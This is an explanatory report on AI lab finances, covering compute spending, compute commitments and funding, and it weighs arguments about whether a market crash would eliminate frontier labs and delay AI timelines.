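# Whether a collapse of the AI industry would remove the frontier labs, and what downturns do to AI timelines

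## What frontier labs live on and what counts as a collapse

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best in the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies, while Google DeepMind and several others belong to larger firms. The models need enormous amounts of computing power, and for most of their short history the labs have spent far more on it than they earned. Investors, lenders and richer partners have covered the difference. The debate about an "AI bubble" is about whether they will keep paying, and a steep fall in AI shares in November 2026 made that question more pressing. If the funding stopped, some labs might close, shrink or change hands, and the more powerful AI they are trying to build might arrive later than forecasters now expect.

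### How money becomes a model

Most of a lab's money goes on compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are housed by the hundred thousand in data centres. The industry measures the size of a data centre by the electricity it draws. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spending on lasting assets like these is called capital spending. Because most of the cost comes up front, the owner of a finished data centre gains in a crash by keeping the chips busy at almost any price that covers power and upkeep, even if the company that ordered the capacity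 has gone.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from about 0.2 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest of which are known as hyperscalers.

Once a lab has chips, it still has to make the model, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Finally, the developer builds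 the model into a product and releases it. Every later use of the model, called inference, also takes compute, and models that reason at length before answering take more.

Final training runs account for a modest share of what a lab spends on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took only 9.6% of that. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The estimates are very uncertain. For example, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu had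 to guess.

A lab that runs short of money cannot save much by cancelling one big training run; it has to cut research into better methods. Denain and Wu also reason that if most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a company that learns this from the leaders should be able to skip part of it. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

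Figures for whole companies show how research compares with the other bills. Epoch AI has split the spending of three developers for which it could find enough data:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Share spent on compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
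| Share spent on compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Share spent on staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The Chinese columns come from stock-market filings. The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's projections, and its total was too low. Anthropic's draft prospectus put operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to a Reuters report relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The general pattern has held since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split more evenly between serving customers and other uses.

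### Who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, meaning that neither has another profitable business to fund its AI work. They depend on revenue from customers and on the money they can raise. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, with Anthropic's growing even faster. Anthropic also took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

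The labs have nonetheless depended on outside money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion that Anthropic has raised, most of it still unspent. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion or so before fees.

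This money has to cover compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing power over several years. A lab must often pay for that computing power even if it does not use it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

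Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are funded by their parent companies, which earn large profits from advertising and, in Google's case, cloud computing, and own huge numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of that compute serves cloud customers or ranks content and advertisements, so Google DeepMind may have had no more to work with than OpenAI. Whether these labs keep their budgets depends less on outside investors than on how their parents' managers choose to use the profits. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, though Epoch AI could not say on what scale.

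xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok, is harder to place. It is now part of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX reports its AI business as a segment named "Super Intelligence", which covers Grok, the social network X and computing capacity that it leases to others. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives the segment's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $7.56 billion, nearly three times the figure for the quarter before. In the same quarter the segment's capital spending came to $16.44 billion, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) records, while the operating profit of SpaceX as a whole was $2.79 billion.

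SpaceXAI, as Epoch AI calls the lab, therefore has a parent with other income, but the parent's profits could not fund the present pace of building. Some revenue also comes from rival labs. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire SpaceX data centre in Memphis and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Dina counts Anthropic's contracts with xAI among those that are easier to exit, so trouble at Anthropic could quickly hurt SpaceX.

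Epoch AI lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable Chinese developers near the frontier. Alibaba can draw on its large e-commerce business and ByteDance on TikTok, while MiniMax and Z.ai raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Fortune (2026) found that the Chinese firms, like the American labs, are struggling with expensive research and large capital spending commitments.

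### What might burst

People who speak of the AI bubble bursting may mean that share prices fall, new funding stops, or spending on AI falls. A downturn can involve one of these without the others.

Suppose a cloud company has a billion shares priced at $200 each. Its older businesses bring in $60 billion of cash a year, and it spends $50 billion of that on data centres. Investors then lose faith in AI, and the share price drops to $100. The shareholders are $100 billion poorer on paper, but they trade shares with other investors, not with the company, so it still takes in its $60 billion and can build everything it had planned.

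Something like this happened in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, because investors doubted that American firms could stay far ahead simply by outspending their rivals. Anthropic's spending, at least, did not fall. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than it spent on compute in the first half of the year.

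The imaginary company is safe because it funds its spending from its own income. A lower share price does hurt a firm that needs to sell new shares. At Anthropic's listing, every $10 off the price would have cost the company about $8 billion. The real hyperscalers have also become less like the imaginary company. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow within months, which leaves them more reliant on lenders than they used to be.

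A stop in funding means that nobody will buy a lab's new shares or lend to it on terms it can accept. The lab can still spend until its cash runs out. Its runway is how long that takes at the current rate of loss, so a lab with $20 billion in the bank that loses $10 billion a year has a runway of two years. Compute commitments keep money flowing to the cloud companies during this time, but they also prevent the lab from extending its runway by renting less.

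The word "collapse" is best kept for cases where total spending on AI development falls and stays down for a year or more, because only a fall in spending takes resources away from AI development directly. Slower growth does not qualify. The number of chips in the world can keep growing even when spending on them falls. Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, three times as much as a year earlier, which implies that the equivalent of about 13 million was added in 2025. If purchases had halved the next year, the stock would still have grown by nearly 7 million, or about a third, leaving aside old chips that owners retire.

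### What can become of a lab

A lab that runs out of money can close. Its staff leave, its contracts lapse and nobody develops its models further.

A lab can also survive but stop training frontier models and sell only the ones it has. The Anthropic column in the table suggests why this might tempt a company in trouble. On those figures, revenue was $4.5 billion and serving users cost $2.7 billion. Without the $4.1 billion for research and training compute, the loss would have shrunk from $5.2 billion to $1.1 billion without any layoffs. The saving might not last, because customers who are free to leave would have good reason to do so once a competitor offered a better model. Even if the company survived, it would no longer be a frontier lab.

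A lab can also continue under another owner, as xAI has done without a crash. Whether a takeover reduces the number of frontier labs depends on the buyer. The number stays the same if the buyer has no frontier lab of its own and keeps paying for training. If Google bought a lab and merged it into Google DeepMind, there would be one fewer, though many of the same people might carry on the same work.

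### What a collapse might delay

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level. The level that matters most in these debates is transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That definition is loose, so forecasters often use milestones that are easier to check. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one working day succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

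Labs reach these milestones by using more compute and through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same capability with less compute. A collapse would slow the growth of compute. It could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which take up much of the research money.

A collapse could remove several frontier labs with little delay to AI progress if their researchers and rented chips moved quickly to the surviving labs. It could also leave every lab in business but with too little money to make much progress. Forecasters therefore have to estimate separately how many frontier labs would survive a collapse and how much it would delay the milestones toward transformative AI.

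## The case that a collapse would end the labs and stall AI

Some critics of the AI industry think a collapse would put the independent labs out of business and nearly stop progress at the frontier. No single author makes the whole argument, but several people have made parts of it, including the head of a frontier lab.

### Why progress might depend on investors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that performance on many tasks is log-linear in how long a lab trains the model. This means that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training by the same factor. If ten times as much training lifts a model's score on a test from 50 to 60, reaching 70 takes a hundred times the original amount. If that pattern holds, steady progress needs compute that grows exponentially.

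In a reply to Benjamin Todd, who had written that AI shares could crash, a reader argued that compute and methods have improved exponentially because investment and the number of people joining the field have grown exponentially. A burst bubble would break both of those trends, so the reader expected a crash to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash that began in 2000 slowed the internet. The reader also contrasted AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have slowed the phone's development.

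The AI labs have no such cushion. Ed Zitron, one of the industry's best-known critics, calculates in *Don't Look Up*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, that OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of the year. Investors put up such sums because they expect large profits later. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post by the campaigner Remmelt, pointed out that losing this expectation could start a cycle. If models stopped improving quickly, investors could stop funding the labs, which would then cut costs and slow improvement further.

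A lab in this position would also struggle to shrink, because it could dismiss researchers and cancel experiments but would still owe the cloud companies for the compute it had ordered. A data centre takes a year or two to build and reserve, so a lab has to order compute based on revenue it does not yet have. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought compute on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came one year late, "then you go bankrupt". Fortune (2026) reported that he therefore preferred to risk having too little compute.

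### Zitron on the contracts

Zitron argues that the labs have already guessed wrong. In Where's Your Ed At in August 2026, he estimated that OpenAI had to pay more than $800 billion by the end of 2030, including about $147 billion by the end of 2027. He wrote that it would have to raise $100 billion to $200 billion nearly every year to keep going. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had supplied $110 billion of its latest $122 billion round, and Zitron doubted that they could do so again. Amazon was spending more cash than its business brought in, SoftBank was borrowing heavily against its holdings, and Nvidia's chief executive had said that the company's $30 billion would probably be its last investment in OpenAI.

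Zitron (2026) thinks loans will be no easier for the labs to get. In *Credit Crunch*, he expects them to need at least $50 billion of new debt a year, probably with "junk" credit ratings, which mark a borrower as risky. Ten-year US government bonds were paying more than 5.3% at the time, which raised borrowing costs for everyone.

In *The OpenAI Bubble*, published in July 2026, Zitron imagines the full chain of events happening in 2027. Hyperscalers slow their spending, Nvidia's growth falters and banks become wary of data centres. The labs then ask for money just as everyone else is cutting back. OpenAI fails to pay Oracle, CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, which carry heavy debts and cannot find another customer of that size. Investors doubt that any AI start-up can succeed where the best-funded one failed, and lending for data centres dries up.

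In Where's Your Ed At's *What If...We're In An AI Bubble?*, Zitron disputes the objection that OpenAI's troubles are its own and that Anthropic could take over its business. He argues that if OpenAI collapsed, Cerebras would lose more than 80% of its revenue and CoreWeave would break the terms of its loans, and that Anthropic depends on outside money too. Zitron's *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (1 December 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at more than $895 billion, including more than $435 billion that it cannot cancel. The part it cannot cancel limits how far the company could shrink.

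Zitron shows convincingly that the labs cannot meet these contracts from their present revenue. He then argues that OpenAI must either become the most successful company in history or run out of money, but it could also renegotiate. Zitron himself thinks Microsoft or Amazon might give OpenAI longer to pay, though he expects Oracle to sue.

### Remmelt's forecast

Remmelt, who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, put numbers on the chance of a crash. Remmelt (2024), in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, forecast that within five years there would be "a large reduction in investment in AI" and a corresponding crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months. The estimate then moved a great deal:

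| Date | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | 80% or more | Investment above $600 billion a year, with little revenue and no profit at the major labs |
| 10 October 2024 | 90% or more | None stated |
| 11 November 2024 | 80% | The incoming US administration's ties to technology investors |
| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Technology leaders' fast-growing influence on the government |
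| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft's cancelled data centre deals and cheap competition from DeepSeek |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | OpenAI's difficulty in producing GPT-5 and a possible recession |
| 17 March 2025 | 70% | A longer review of the evidence on both sides |

The last figure still refers to August 2029. Remmelt never defined "large", and three months is much shorter than the year or more that a collapse lasts. If AI spending dropped for two quarters and then recovered, the forecast would be right even if every lab stayed in business. As Remmelt noted in February 2025, the fall might also start from a much higher level. If investment tripled and then fell by a third, it would still be double its starting level.

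Remmelt wants to use a crash to restrict AI. Remmelt argues that executives who are short of money would find it harder to fight regulation, while journalists would turn on the companies and the public would be angry about the waste. Among other measures, Remmelt favours requiring approval before release, with developers designing models for specified uses and independent auditors checking the safety tests. Warnings about powerful AI would persuade few people after a crash, so the campaign for restrictions would need allies such as artists, environmentalists and privacy advocates.

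Remmelt does not expect a crash to end AI for good, but thinks it would give campaigners an opening before the industry recovered. Remmelt considers this urgent, fearing that companies could automate major sectors of physical work within 20 years and put the world on a path to extinction. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the US government might support the companies and prevent a crash. Remmelt disagreed, but said that public funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises chipmaking, could be a reason to reconsider.

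### Who would keep the models running

A lab's work survives its insolvency. A trained model is a set of files that a buyer can copy, and researchers take their knowledge to their next employer. If OpenAI ran out of money, another company could in principle be running its models within days.

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow answered this objection in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023). He argued that even someone who bought a bankrupt lab's models and servers for "pennies on the dollar" would face an enormous electricity bill, so the big models would disappear, leaving small ones that run on ordinary computers. He repeated the prediction in January 2026 in *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, arguing that most models will disappear because the data centres will be unprofitable to run.

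The costs of running the models do not support this. Running a data centre costs little compared with building one, so a buyer who got the building and chips cheaply would avoid most of the expense. Customers' payments also cover a good deal of electricity. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained, show revenue of $13.07 billion and a "cost of revenue", the direct cost of providing the service, of $7.5 billion. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (2026) points out that this is a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% the year before.

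Zitron suspects that labs hide some of the cost of running their models under sales and marketing. Even if all $5.73 billion of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending were really for running models, the total cost of running them would be $13.23 billion, only about 1% more than revenue. A new owner could probably close that gap by limiting free use. Paying for the next generation of models would be much harder, so that part of Doctorow's worry still holds.

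Doctorow wants to pop the bubble and salvage what people can, according to Salon (2026). The software engineer Stephen Diehl would also welcome a crash, but he expects a livelier aftermath with plenty of useful work on AI. In *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst*, he calls the crash a "purification" and predicts that it would end the race to build ever larger models. The server farms, open models and research papers would remain, and small teams could buy computing power cheaply and build tools that customers want.

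### Where the chain can break

Todd replied to the reader that share prices could crash without investment falling much, but conceded that this had become less plausible as the hyperscalers borrowed more. Todd added that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending today, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and new advances could attract more investment in the meantime. The reader then dropped the claim that falling investment and slower progress would probably reinforce each other.

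Funding and chips need not disappear together either. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* observed that a lab can cut training and research at short notice, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore hurt the cloud companies most and make compute cheap. Remmelt accepted this and thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could wait out a crash, especially if they had just raised a large sum. This exchange took place in April 2025, before Anthropic signed most of its biggest contracts. A lab that has promised to pay the old price gains nothing when the market price falls, unless its supplier renegotiates or bankruptcy releases it from the contract. Cheap compute would help its rivals, newcomers and whoever bought its models more than it would help the lab.

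Remmelt even worried that a crash could help research. Managers would stop pressing researchers to release products, and some researchers might use the idle chips to find methods that need less data and compute, which would be algorithmic progress during the expected stall.

Whether one lab's failure would spread depends a lot on why it failed. A commenter argued that when one AI company fails, its expected profits move to another. Remmelt replied that the industry depends on stories about future returns, so a failure at the leader would frighten investors everywhere. Every lab would be in trouble if OpenAI failed because customers no longer wanted AI, but if they had switched to Claude because they preferred it, investors would have a reason to back Anthropic. Much of Zitron's own account fits the second case, since he describes OpenAI as losing ground to a younger competitor. Customers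 would still want AI in that case, though the unpaid loans could still do damage.

Zitron also expects part of the industry to survive. In *The OpenAI Bubble*, he describes OpenAI as "likely folding into Microsoft", which would then raise prices and use far less compute. Remmelt, too, finds it hard to imagine OpenAI doing anything other than shrinking or finding a buyer. In a Vanity Fair interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Zitron said that without the financial excess, language models are probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry". That is more than twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue. An industry that size could support several developers, but not at today's research budgets, since OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025.

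### How earlier predictions have fared

Zitron has predicted trouble for years, and much of it has not happened. In November 2024 he called Meta a dying company and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In the first half of 2026, revenue was up 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft, and profits were up at all three.

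He misjudged the technology too. In 2024 he saw no signs that models built on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, could do significantly more than they already did. simianwords, a commenter who collects his predictions, notes that he said this before models that reason at length came out. In spring 2025, he wrote in Where's Your Ed At's *Reality Check* that he saw no evidence that OpenAI had a marketable agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks on its own. A year later he conceded that AI's improvement at writing code might have helped Anthropic grow. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* concluded in April 2026 that his claims about low usage and poor efficiency no longer held up.

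His best-known warning has held up better. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published on Where's Your Ed At in July 2024, he listed what OpenAI would need to last more than two years, including more money than any start-up had ever raised. OpenAI lasted, but, consistent with his warning, it announced funding rounds of $40 billion in 2025 and $122 billion in 2026.

Doctorow wrote in 2023 that he could not think of a single use for AI that was both low-stakes and lucrative. Remmelt complained in March 2025 that OpenAI had failed to build anything worth calling GPT-5, which it released that August. Remmelt also made a bet. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and receive $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant at least two of the following:

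- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Both labs have far exceeded their thresholds in both years, so Remmelt has lost the bet regardless of what happens to Nvidia. Within two weeks of announcing it, Remmelt had cut the estimated chance of winning from a quarter to an eighth, because it was hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. Remmelt most expected investment to fall while customers kept paying, but the bet did not test this because the two bettors had failed to agree on how to measure it.

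In most of these misses, the critics underestimated demand or technical progress. They have been less wrong about the labs' need for outside money. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, but its operating loss grew from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion.

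## The case that frontier AI would survive a crash with little delay

Many people who think AI shares could crash still expect powerful AI to arrive roughly on schedule. Some think today's labs would carry on after a bad year or two. Others expect some independent labs to fail, but think Google, another rich company or a Chinese developer would continue the work.

### A bad year or two

In autumn 2025, when talk of an AI bubble had suddenly become common, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, did not think AI was in a bubble like that of 2000, with prices that no plausible future profits could justify. He thought there could easily be a bubble in the weaker sense that prices would drop a lot at some point. He put the chance at about 25% that the Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies, would fall by 20% and stay down for six months within the next few years.

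By Mowshowitz's count, the wider market had fallen that far about five times in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in any three years is about 26%, so his forecast adds almost no extra risk on account of AI.

Mowshowitz was calm for several reasons. AI companies needed their revenue to grow by 100% to 200% a year, and it was growing faster than that. Share prices of about 28 times expected yearly profits did not alarm him for companies growing by around 20% a year. Compute was scarce, and even older chips were getting more expensive to rent. Critics said those chips would soon be worthless, but he replied that this could happen by 2028 only if compute had become so plentiful that AI was advancing very fast, or if AI had turned out to have few uses, and he found neither plausible.

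Mowshowitz also explained how AI shares could crash without AI having failed. Their prices reflect a small chance of an enormous payoff. If that payoff starts to look less likely or further away, prices fall, and the fall can lead to further falls. People would then say that the bubble had burst, even if AI went on to transform the economy. Prices can also drop for bad reasons, as Mowshowitz thought they had in early 2025, when investors sold AI shares because of DeepSeek's cheap model. In his view, the news should if anything have raised prices. He allowed that a fall might reflect a real slowdown in AI, but thought most falls would have little lasting effect and would "presumably slow down progress slightly".

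Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, gives another reason why share prices can diverge from progress in the technology. Investors can't bet directly on "AI being a big deal", so they buy things that roughly track it, such as chips, data centres and companies that do a lot of AI business, and some of these track it badly.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considered a bigger fall and expected a longer delay. In 2024 he wrote that a 50% drop in AI share prices could "maybe" push back his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive by a couple of years. Less capital would be available, and start-ups without revenue might fail because they could not raise any. A crash might also show that investors had come to expect slower adoption of AI. Part of the change in Todd's estimate may therefore reflect what he would learn from the crash rather than any delay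 it would cause.

Todd did not think such a drop would be unusual. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022 and more than half in both 2018 and 2020. Option prices implied about a 15% chance that the shares would halve in any given year. He thought one year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough to cause a sell-off, even while the models were still improving.

The 2022 crash supports Todd's view that the technology can advance while shares fall, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But the labs needed far less money then. Replying later to the reader who thought a crash would slow AI sharply, Todd agreed that capabilities would slow "a lot for that time" if investment in compute fell significantly and stayed down. His estimate of a couple of years was for a fall in share prices, and he gave no figure for a collapse in spending.

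Mowshowitz's forecast is about share prices, and a 20% fall is mild compared with a collapse. Compute commitments would also make it harder for a lab such as Anthropic to get through a bad year.

The November 2026 fall in AI shares does not yet show whether his forecast is right, because prices would have to stay down until at least spring 2027. On 23 November, Krugman (2026) noted in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* that the fall was still smaller than the dot-com bust, in which the Nasdaq lost 70%. He added that the bust had also begun with a fall of roughly this size.

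### Other companies take over

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in The Free Press in summer 2026 that one or more major AI companies might go bankrupt, but he thought this would matter little to society because the foundation for building AI models would remain and keep growing. He pointed out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and that homebuilders kept building after the housing crash. But they built far fewer homes for years, and a forecast of when AI will reach a given level depends on the pace of building.

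The investor Ruchir Sharma is much gloomier about the boom but also expects the technology to outlast it. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his October article in Foreign Affairs, reports his view that if the bubble burst, many of about 70,000 AI start-ups would fail and a few survivors would carry the technology forward. Few of those start-ups train frontier models, so their failure would be little evidence of how the labs would fare. Sharma also thinks productivity gains may take decades to appear, which implies long timelines even without a crash.

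Around the end of 2025, a commenter on an online forum expected that even if a bubble burst before 2031, some companies, such as Google, would survive in reasonable shape. They could then hire researchers from the failed companies and take over data centre sites that were almost ready.

The commenter thought that progress would continue if at least one company had two to four gigawatts of computing capacity for training by 2030, and as much again for serving users. This would take revenue of about $40 billion to $80 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue has already passed the lower figure. But that figure does not cover staff or other costs, and a crash could reduce revenue.

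The comment is probably by Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware. It relies on the same analysis of chip supply as *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, in which Nesov argues that OpenAI is at a disadvantage because it lacks large-scale access to Google's own chips. He expects OpenAI to need a later generation of Nvidia systems before it can offer all its users models as large as those Google and Anthropic could offer in 2026 and 2027. If he is right, a crash that removed only OpenAI would leave the companies best placed to train and run larger models.

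### How much less compute in 2031

The commenter also estimated how a burst would affect training compute. On an optimistic projection, models in 2031 would be trained with 200 to 400 times as much compute as the best models available when the commenter wrote. A burst might reduce the 2031 figure to as little as a third of that.

Dividing by three leaves an increase of about 67 to 133 times, which the commenter estimates is still roughly as large as the step from GPT-3 to the first version of GPT-4. A 200-fold increase takes 7.6 doublings and a 400-fold increase takes 8.6, while a factor of three is only 1.6 doublings. If gains follow the log-linear pattern that Amodei described, losing two-thirds of the compute would therefore remove only about a fifth of the expected gain from larger training runs.

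The length of the delay depends on how fast compute is growing at the time. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI page listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. At that pace, making up a threefold shortfall (1.6 doublings) would take about 11 months. But the commenter expects growth to slow a lot around 2030, when each leading company has about ten gigawatts and can add compute little faster than chips improve per dollar. If compute were then growing by, say, 40% a year, making up the shortfall would take more than three years.

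The factor of three is a guess, and the commenter did not explain how a burst would produce it. It also covers only the training of models, not the experiments that take up more of a lab's research compute. But the commenter suspected that developers might run short of text to train on before 2030. If they did, extra compute would be less useful, so losing it would matter less.

The commenter was replying to a sceptic who doubted the projection for a different reason. The sceptic argued that new models kept getting better but still failed on problems unlike those in their training data, so more compute might not bring a real change in what they could do. The sceptic gave the commenter's scenario perhaps a 20% chance.

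So even people who expect little delay can disagree by years. Mowshowitz didn't specify how long "slightly" was, and it could mean weeks. The 2031 estimate implies a delay of about one year if compute is still growing quickly and more than three years if it is not. Todd's figure was a couple of years. They were also considering different events, from a 20% fall in the Nasdaq to the failure of several labs.

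### Whether a crash would favour China

If American labs failed, Chinese developers might take over some of their customers or even the lead. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in December 2025, makes this case. In its scenario, the crash begins when investors notice that models have stopped improving quickly and that few users pay. American companies then lay off staff, raise prices and look for military contracts. Chinese developers, with their mix of state and private funding, keep offering cheap open models and win over the developing countries that the Americans have neglected. Once those countries have built Chinese AI into their infrastructure, switching becomes expensive.

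The premise that models had stopped improving quickly looks wrong after the progress of 2026, though a crash could start even if models are still improving quickly. The argument is also mainly about who sells the most AI. Chatham House describes Chinese developers as concentrating on gradual improvements and practical uses. A country could win the most customers that way without advancing the frontier as fast as American labs have.

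Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) that a crash might help China at the frontier too. In his view, advanced chips are the main bottleneck for Chinese developers, and the shortage is one reason they have favoured practical uses over the most advanced models. A crash would probably leave chipmakers with unsold chips. They would press the US government to relax its limits on exports to China, and a government facing a recession might agree. With enough chips, China could try to build the world's most capable models.

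The US government had already relaxed some limits during the boom. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some less advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In November, Webster warned that officials had also raised the idea of selling the much more powerful H200. Chatham House noted that by mid-December President Trump had announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. China may therefore not need a crash to get better chips. Chatham House also thought the US might respond to a crash by tightening its controls, the opposite of what Webster feared.

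*The asymmetric fallout*, an August 2026 article in The Week by a doctoral student at an Indian university, argues that the US would withstand a crash better than its exposure to the stock market suggests. The student notes that the American armed forces have spent a decade building ways to bring AI into command systems, logistics and autonomous vehicles, and argues that these programmes would not disappear if Nvidia's shares fell. In the student's view, China's state banks would protect its developers from nervous investors, but the country would still depend on others for computing hardware, which might become even harder to get if a crash left fewer and more cautious chip companies.

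Webster and the student disagree about chips, but both could be right at different times. Just after a crash, there would be a glut, because chips ordered during the boom would still be arriving as demand fell. A shortage could follow once suppliers had closed or cut production.

The military argument is a weaker reason to expect quick progress. The student gives no figure for what the armed forces would spend, and the forces could keep using existing models for years without paying anyone to train better ones. Military programmes might preserve much of America's military advantage while the frontier labs shrank.

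### Who would replace the investors

The main objection to expecting little delay is that current timelines depend on the labs continuing to raise huge sums. A reader raised it in the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, after someone claimed that a financial crisis would have "at most modest effects" on timelines. The reader noted that the money pays for skilled people to produce training data as well as for data centres, and suggested that investors in a crisis might turn down even good investments because refusing would look responsible.

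Another participant replied that the US government could in theory sponsor an AI project directly, and that the Chinese Communist Party could do the same in China. The programme would have to be very large, since a sum the size of the CHIPS Act, Remmelt's benchmark for public support, would cover only about a third of Anthropic's compute commitments. A government could pay for one project without rescuing every lab, but it would need time to decide and to organise the work. The participant who raised state sponsorship also doubted that money was the only obstacle, and suspected that AI would not reach superhuman ability at research without new designs.

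The other reply is that the richest companies do not need investors. Remmelt forecast a crash but observed that Google and Microsoft emerged from the dot-com bust to dominate the US economy, and that their main businesses now bring in enough cash for their chief executives to "throw money at AI". Todd adds that the hyperscalers' revenues do not rise and fall much with the economy.

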